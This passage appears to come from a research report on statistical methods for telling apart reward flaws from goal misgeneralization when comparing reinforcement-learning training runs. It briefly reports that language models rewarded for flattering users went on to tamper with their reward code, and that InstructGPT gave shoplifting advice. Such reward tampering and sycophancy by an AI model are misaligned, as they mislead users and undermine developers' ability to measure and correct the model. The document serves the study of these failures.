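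**Smaller models.** A lab can do the full comparison on a small model and check the result with a few runs of the large one. This assumes that the reward has a similar effect on both. If the lab also uses the small model to estimate σ, it assumes that the runs vary by a similar amount, and the results from Feng and colleagues show that this can be true of one behaviour and false of another. For acknowledging failure, the ranges they report imply a σ of about 17 points in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, 22 in a 1-billion-parameter model from another family, and 20 in a 32-billion-parameter model. For the share of puzzles solved, the corresponding figures are about 4, 3 and 11. A plan based on the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have been about right for the first behaviour in the largest model and seven or eight times too small for the second. (The largest model also learned to report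 failures from its prompt instead of from training examples, so size may not explain the difference.)

Shortening the training runs risks making a comparison uninformative. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests a method for preventing reward hacking in a small simulated environment, mostly with one seed per condition. Its pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agents did not hack the reward, but the paper acknowledges that they may have learned too little to be able to. More runs of that length would have given the same uninformative result.

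**Earlier runs.** A developer may have a σ from previous training runs with a similar model and the same behavioural test. It is especially valuable for a small comparison, because a t-test with only a few runs pays a heavy price for estimating σ from the same data. If σ is 20 points, the smallest effects that a study can detect with 80% power are:

| Runs per arm | σ known from earlier runs | σ estimated from the comparison itself |
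|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 points | 113 points |
| 3 | 46 points | 61 points |
| 5 | 35 points | 40 points |
| 10 | 25 points | 26 points |
| 20 | 18 points | 18 points |

With two runs per arm, a t-test would need an effect of 113 points to reach 80% power, which is impossible because a rate cannot change by more than 100 points. If σ is known from earlier runs, the same four runs could detect an effect of 56 points. But the earlier runs have to be relevant. If the new reward makes behaviour less stable, the old σ will be too low and the lab will get too many false positives.

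Repeating only the later part of training takes less compute than starting again. Feng and colleagues saved a run at step 150 of 300, including the state of its random number generator, and continued it ten times, varying only the randomness in the model's later attempts. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final rate of acknowledging failure ranged from 11% to 88%. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 10 points, compared with about 17 for complete retraining, so restarting halfway captured only about a third of the variance. A study planned using the standard deviation from restarted runs would therefore have only about a third of the runs it needs.

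A lab could also correct the reward halfway through training and compare the continued runs, but this would measure the correction's effect on a partly trained model, which may already have learned to hack the reward.

**Reducing the variation.** Since n is proportional to σ², a training method with a third of the standard deviation needs only a ninth of the runs. Verma found roughly this difference between 4-bit and 16-bit training, which cut the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to six or seven. Feng and colleagues made their models acknowledge failure more consistently by penalizing them for moving away from the starting policy on failed attempts, though the 1.5-billion-parameter models then solved fewer puzzles. Such changes reduce the number of runs needed but also alter what the comparison measures, since a reward that does little harm under a strong penalty could do more harm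 without it.

### Adding runs in batches

A lab that does not know how large the effect is may prefer to train a few runs, look at the results, and continue only if they are unclear. Repeating an ordinary test in this way produces too many false positives. If the reward has no effect and the lab tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, it will find a "significant" difference at some point about 14% of the time.

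AdaStop, the method of Mathieu and colleagues, avoids this by dividing the 5% among the planned looks at the data. The lab chooses a batch size N and a maximum number of batches K in advance. After each batch, a permutation test compares all the runs so far, with a false-positive allowance of 5%/K. The lab stops when the test finds a difference or after K batches.

With batches of five and a maximum of 30 runs per arm, there are six looks at the data, each with a significance threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The first look compares five runs with five, so it can end the study only if every run in one arm scores higher than every run in the other, which gives p = 0.0079.

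Mathieu and colleagues compared SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with three others on simulated robots. On one task, five runs per algorithm were enough to distinguish SAC from PPO. On another, ten runs were enough to distinguish SAC from two of the others, but 30 were not enough to distinguish it from PPO. AdaStop reports that SAC and PPO perform equally on that task, but 30 runs can miss a small difference, so that conclusion is too strong.

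The method suits labs that train several models in parallel, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. But for small samples, its guarantee applies to the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical, so a correction that changed only the variation between runs, and not their average score, could also lead to a positive result. Mathieu and colleagues advise planning for a maximum of at least 30 runs per arm, although a large effect may end the study much sooner. A study that stops early because the difference looks large tends to overestimate that difference, for the same reason that small studies do.

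### Dividing a fixed budget

Once a lab has decided what it can spend, it has to divide the money between training runs and test answers. Suppose one run costs as much as c answers. With σ² as the variance between runs and v as the variance of a single answer, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from collecting

m = √(c × v) / σ

answers per run. With σ at 0.10, v at 0.21 and a run that costs as much as 10,000 answers, m is about 460. At that point, noise in the answers adds less than 5% to the variance of a run's score, so ten times as many answers would improve the estimate very little. Any remaining money should go to more runs.

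The arm that varies more should get more runs, in proportion to its standard deviation. If the standard deviations from Mendi and Bent's comparison were accurate, 27 runs with the first reward and 7 with the second would detect the same effect as 23 with each, a total of 34 runs instead of 46.

Runs that differ in other ways can also contribute to the same comparison. The accuracy effect that survived in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* was a 6.9-point difference between training recipes. This is smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the study's best and worst seeds, but it comes from 15 separately trained models rather than one pair, and a permutation test gives p = 0.0008. A lab that is already training several variants of a model could test a corrected reward in the same way, by randomly assigning half of the variants to each reward. This assumes that the correction has a similar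 enough effect across variants for an average to be useful.

Simulators such as SimHack could save even more, but they replace training runs with assumptions about how training works. SimHack could help a lab decide how long to train or which settings to try first, but it could not replace the runs that use the corrected reward, because its tests did not involve a changed reward.

### When a few runs are enough

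Most of these problems disappear when the effect is very large. *PolicyLong* (2026) compares two ways of training a language model to handle long texts, using three pairs of runs. The average gap was 1.67 points, and the standard deviation within each method was at most 0.16. The effect was therefore about ten σ, for which the formula gives less than one run per arm. The paired t-test gave p ≈ 0.004 and an interval of 1.19 to 2.14 points.

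A sign-flip test on three pairs could not have given a p-value below 0.25, so this result depends on the t-test's assumption that the paired differences are normally distributed. That assumption may be reasonable for benchmark scores that are this close together.

Small studies are best suited to behaviours that training specifies closely. The base models in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, while the fine-tuned models did so about 98% of the time. All three seeds gave the same result on this measure, even though their accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points. The training examples contained Greek reasoning, so every run was trained directly to produce it.

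Feng and colleagues tested this idea with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the training examples included the phrase without any rule for when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When the examples tied it to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning. Similarly, a few runs may show whether a corrected reward stops a hack, but not how it changes side effects that neither the original nor the corrected reward scores.

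Rare outcomes still need large samples, since three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

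## Attributing a failure to the reward or to the learned goal

A lab that has trained enough runs to know the failure rate under each reward almost exactly still has to work out what the two rates imply about the cause of the failure. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes each training run as one sample from a probability distribution over finished models. The paper studies the effect of removing training examples, but the same view applies to rewards. Correcting the reward changes how often training produces each kind of model, so the question of whether the reward caused the failure rarely has a yes-or-no answer.

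### Four pairs of failure rates

If 90% of runs fail under the flawed reward and 5% under the intended one, correcting the reward prevents most failures. The failure can still occur without a flawed reward, so a developer who corrects the reward and trains a single new model has a 5% chance that it will fail.

These rates do not show that the reward was the only cause. Suppose the lab keeps the flawed reward but trains on more varied levels, and the failure rate again drops to 5%. Either change alone prevents nearly all failures, because the failure needs both the faulty reward and the narrow training data. Dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100% therefore makes no sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the result of one experiment to both kinds of fault. Language models that could earn reward in minor unintended ways,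 such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

With rates of 90% and 85%, the correction hardly helps, so the fault it removed cannot be the main explanation. Rewards could still be responsible, because the corrected reward may also fit the wrong goal in nearly every training situation, as the CoinRun reward did. Both arms may also have inherited the goal from earlier training. When Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then on another that shared its colour or shape, the agents came to value the shared feature more, and the second goal's new feature much less, than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order could significantly change an agent's final preferences. A lab that corrects only the last reward might therefore see little change even if an earlier reward had shaped the goal.

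It may also be possible to fix the failure without changing the reward. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer tests after the monsters were gone. Agents trained with the same reward in 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

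Failure rates of 40% and 35% have the same five-point gap, but most runs now succeed under either reward. A good run after the correction is weak evidence that the correction helped, because 60% of runs would have been good without it. Retraining is a realistic remedy, because if the lab trains three models with the intended reward, the chance that all three fail is 0.35³, or about 4%. This helps only if the lab has a test that shows which of them failed.

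If the failure rate is 10% with the flawed reward and 0% without it, the flaw is necessary for the failure, although it is rarely enough to produce it. The lab would therefore be wrong to blame bad luck alone, even though nine out of ten runs with the flawed reward are fine.

That conclusion depends on the true failure rate being zero. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies this rule to drug trials that recorded no harmful effects, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

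### What a single run can prove

If one agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal, then that kind of failure does not require a faulty reward, however many other runs turn out well. Langosco and colleagues found such behaviour in a maze where agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

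Proving that a failure came from the learned goal requires a reward that was correct throughout training, which is hard to establish outside a game. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. They suspected that it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and applied this to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded harmful advice. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues leave open whether the failure was goal misgeneralization.

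A single good run under the intended reward shows that training can succeed, but it is weak evidence about how often training fails, because a procedure that fails 95% of the time still produces a good run one time in twenty. A single bad run is no better as evidence of frequency, and the lab may have found it by searching through many runs, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found Agent-439 among 512 agents. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples show that it can happen but provide little information about how likely it is.

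A failure under the intended reward also does not explain a failure under the flawed one. If 90% of models fail under the flawed reward and 5% fail under the intended one, a lab could produce a bad model with the intended reward by training about 20 models. The flawed reward would still cause most of the failures that occur when the lab uses it.

### From the training procedure to one deployed model

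A company choosing a reward for its next model needs to know how the choice affects the failure rate. After a released model has misbehaved, the company may instead ask whether that model would have behaved well if it had been trained with the intended reward. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, call these questions about the "effects of causes" and the "causes of effects". Their example is benfluorex, a diabetes drug that France withdrew after studies linked it to heart disease. If a patient with heart disease sues the manufacturer, an expert can testify how much the drug raises the risk. But the court has to decide whether the drug caused this patient's illness, which even perfect evidence about the risk would not settle.

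*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) expresses the court's question as the probability of necessity. This is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did occur. Here it is the probability that a model which failed under the flawed reward would not have failed under the intended one.

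Suppose the failure rates are 80% and 30%. To derive the limits, imagine that each seed has a fixed outcome under each reward, where "seed" stands for all the chance factors in a run. Every seed then belongs to one of four groups, whose sizes have to match the two failure rates. The table shows the two most extreme ways to do this:

| What happens with the seed | As many seeds as possible fail under both | As few seeds as possible fail under both |
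|---|---|---|
| Fails under both rewards | 30% | 10% |
| Fails only under the flawed reward | 50% | 70% |
| Fails only under the intended reward | 0% | 20% |
| Fails under neither | 20% | 0% |

The overlap is at most 30%, because only 30% of seeds fail under the intended reward. It is at least 10%, because 80% and 30% add up to 110%, which is 10 points more than 100%.

Of the 80% of seeds that fail under the flawed reward, the reward was necessary for those that fail only under that reward. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 50/80 = 62.5% and at most 70/80 = 87.5%. In general, if p₁ is the failure rate under the flawed reward and p₀ the rate under the intended one,

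max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

These limits hold only if the seeds do not differ systematically between the arms, which a lab can ensure by drawing them at random. Tian and Pearl show that tightening the limits requires further information or assumptions.

One way to get a single value is to assume monotonicity, which here means that no seed fails only under the intended reward. The overlap is then 30%, and the probability of necessity is exactly 62.5%. In epidemiology, this is the assumption that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone. It is not obviously true of rewards, because correcting a reward changes how training proceeds, and a few seeds that would have been fine might fail as a result. If a seed's outcomes under the two rewards were instead independent, 70% of the failed models would have been good with the intended reward, because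 70% of all models are good with that reward.

The gap between 62.5% and 87.5% comes from not knowing how many seeds fail under both rewards. Training more unpaired runs does not close it, because each seed is trained under only one reward. More runs would only make the estimates of the 80% and 30% failure rates more precise. If a lab trains 20 models per arm and sees 16 and 6 failures, its estimate of the lower limit has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 81%, which more runs would narrow.

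The same limits give quite different answers for the four cases above:

| Failure rate, flawed reward | Failure rate, intended reward | Difference | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 85 points | 94% to 100% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 points | 6% to 17% |
| 40% | 35% | 5 points | 13% to 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | 100% |

If 90% of models fail under the flawed reward and 85% fail under the intended one, the flawed reward caused at most one in six of the failures under it. If the rates are 40% and 35%, it could have caused all of them, provided that none of the same seeds fail under the intended reward. Civil courts often ask whether an exposure more likely than not caused the harm. The answer must be yes if the exposure more than doubles the risk and nothing else distorts the comparison. But Dawid and colleagues warn that a smaller increase in risk does not show that the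 probability of causation is below 50%.

### Running the failed model's seed again

Unlike a patient's treatment, a model's training can be rerun from the start. If training is exactly repeatable, the lab can retrain the failed model from the same seed with the intended reward and check whether it still fails. By running many seeds under both rewards, the lab could count the four groups directly, and a single seed that failed only under the intended reward would refute monotonicity.

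Reinforcement learning makes the result harder to interpret, because the model's own attempts become its training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that changing one training event can change the data the learner receives afterwards, and treats this as part of the effect to be measured. Once the two runs' data differ, whether the corrected run fails may depend on programming details, such as whether the whole program shares one random number generator. Two reasonable versions of the program could give opposite results for the same seed, and no fact about the failed model would settle which result is right.

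A lab can avoid relying on one rerun by using information it had before the two rewards could lead to different results. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain that background information about a case, or knowledge of the process that led to the outcome, can narrow the limits. Suppose half the runs start from base model A and half from base model B, with these failure rates:

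| Base model | Flawed reward | Intended reward | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Both together | 80% | 30% | 62.5% |

Every run from A fails under the flawed reward, so that reward must have caused the failure of the 40% that would have succeeded under the intended reward. No run from B fails under the intended reward, so the flawed reward was necessary for every failure. The overall rates are still 80% and 30%, but knowing the base model removes the gap. It also changes what we can conclude about an individual failed model, since one based on A would probably have failed under the intended reward too, whereas one based on B would certainly have succeeded.

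Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might no longer hold after retraining with a different seed.

### When the two arms look alike

A non-significant difference between the arms does not show that the reward is irrelevant. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, such a result is only an absence of evidence for a difference. Suppose nine of ten runs fail under the flawed reward and six of ten under the intended one. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.30, although the observed failure rate fell by 30 percentage points. The correction may be very effective, but ten runs per arm are too few to show it.

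An equivalence test can support the claim that an effect is too small to matter, though no test can prove that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a common version that uses two one-sided tests. The lab chooses a margin, the smallest effect it would care about. One test checks whether the data rule out an increase as large as the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out a decrease that large. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the lab can treat the arms as equivalent for its purposes. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

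Suppose a score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 10 points, the two arms differ by 2 points on average, and the lab has chosen a margin of 8:

| Runs per arm | Ordinary test | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Not significant | −5.8 to 9.8 points | Inconclusive |
| 40 | Not significant | −1.7 to 5.7 points | Equivalent |

Only the larger study supports the claim that the correction makes no important difference, because the smaller one could have missed an effect of more than 8 points.

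The lab has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could look at the smaller study's interval, choose a margin of 10 points, and declare the arms equivalent. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with lower back pain rate their pain on a 100-millimetre scale. The margin is 9 millimetres, the change at which patients say they feel slightly better. A lab could similarly ask how large a change in the failure rate would affect its decision to adopt the corrected reward.

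A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. If a lab trained 1,000 runs per arm and found failure rates of 90% and 85%, an ordinary significance test would clearly detect the difference. The 90% confidence interval would be about 2.6 to 7.4 points, so with a margin of 10 points the equivalence test would also succeed. The reward would have a real effect, but one that the lab had decided in advance was too small to matter.

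Showing that two averages are equivalent also leaves other possible effects of the reward untested. In an example by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one training point barely changed a model's average prediction but greatly increased the variation between runs. Even if exactly 40% of runs fail under each reward, the probability of necessity can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because the same seeds might fail under both rewards or completely different ones might. A reward that does not affect the failure rate may therefore still have contributed to a particular model's failure.

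### Whether seed-dependent failures count as goal misgeneralization

When the reward is correct but only some seeds produce a model with the intended goal, researchers can attribute the failure to the goal a particular model learned or to a training procedure that left the goal undetermined.

The definition by Shah and colleagues supports the first view, because it applies to a trained model's capabilities and behaviour, regardless of what other seeds would have produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also puts the fault in the model, which it describes as drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. On this view, a maze agent that pursues gems when its designers wanted lines has a misgeneralized goal, even if the next seed would have produced an agent that pursues lines. A company can therefore classify a deployed model without any further training. The view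 also fits the practical problem, since whoever uses the model has to deal with what that model does.

The case for blaming the procedure starts from underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues apply to a whole training pipeline rather than to a model. If the data and reward permit two goals and chance determines which one a model learns, it is misleading to say that the bad model learned the wrong lesson, because the good model also got its goal by chance. Retraining with another seed might remove the failure this time, but the procedure would still produce bad models at the same rate. A lasting remedy has to change the procedure, and the reward may not be the part that needs changing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* keeps the reward and changes how training selects levels. Developers do not need to know the wrong goal in advance to use this method, but they do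 need access to levels in which the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour.

Researchers disagree about whether underspecification leads to goal misgeneralization or goal misspecification. Shah and colleagues treat it as the source of goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it a frequent source of goal misspecification, in which developers specify the wrong goal, and attributes misgeneralization to limited training data. The Google DeepMind paper follows Shah and colleagues, but it also divides the reasons for misaligned behaviour into incorrect training inputs and flawed model cognition, and says these "may not be clearly separable".

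*Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests sorting failures by whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases were the primary cause. Seed-dependent failures fit this scheme badly, because the reward was correct and the runs that learned the intended goal had the same inductive biases. The good and bad runs differ only in their seed, and attributing the failure to a random number isn't useful.

But agents can also fail under a correct reward when the training data favours the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around that corner. An agent that went only to the corner would now miss some of the cheese, so the reward favoured the intended goal. Agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. A critic can fault the training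 procedure for not reliably producing the intended goal, but can't say that the training data gave no reason to prefer it.

The two views are compatible if one applies to models and the other to training procedures. A maze agent can have a misgeneralized goal and also come from an underspecified procedure. The retraining comparison mainly provides evidence about whether the procedure is underspecified. To show that the agent has a misgeneralized goal, researchers have to test the agent itself and check that its reward was correct during training.
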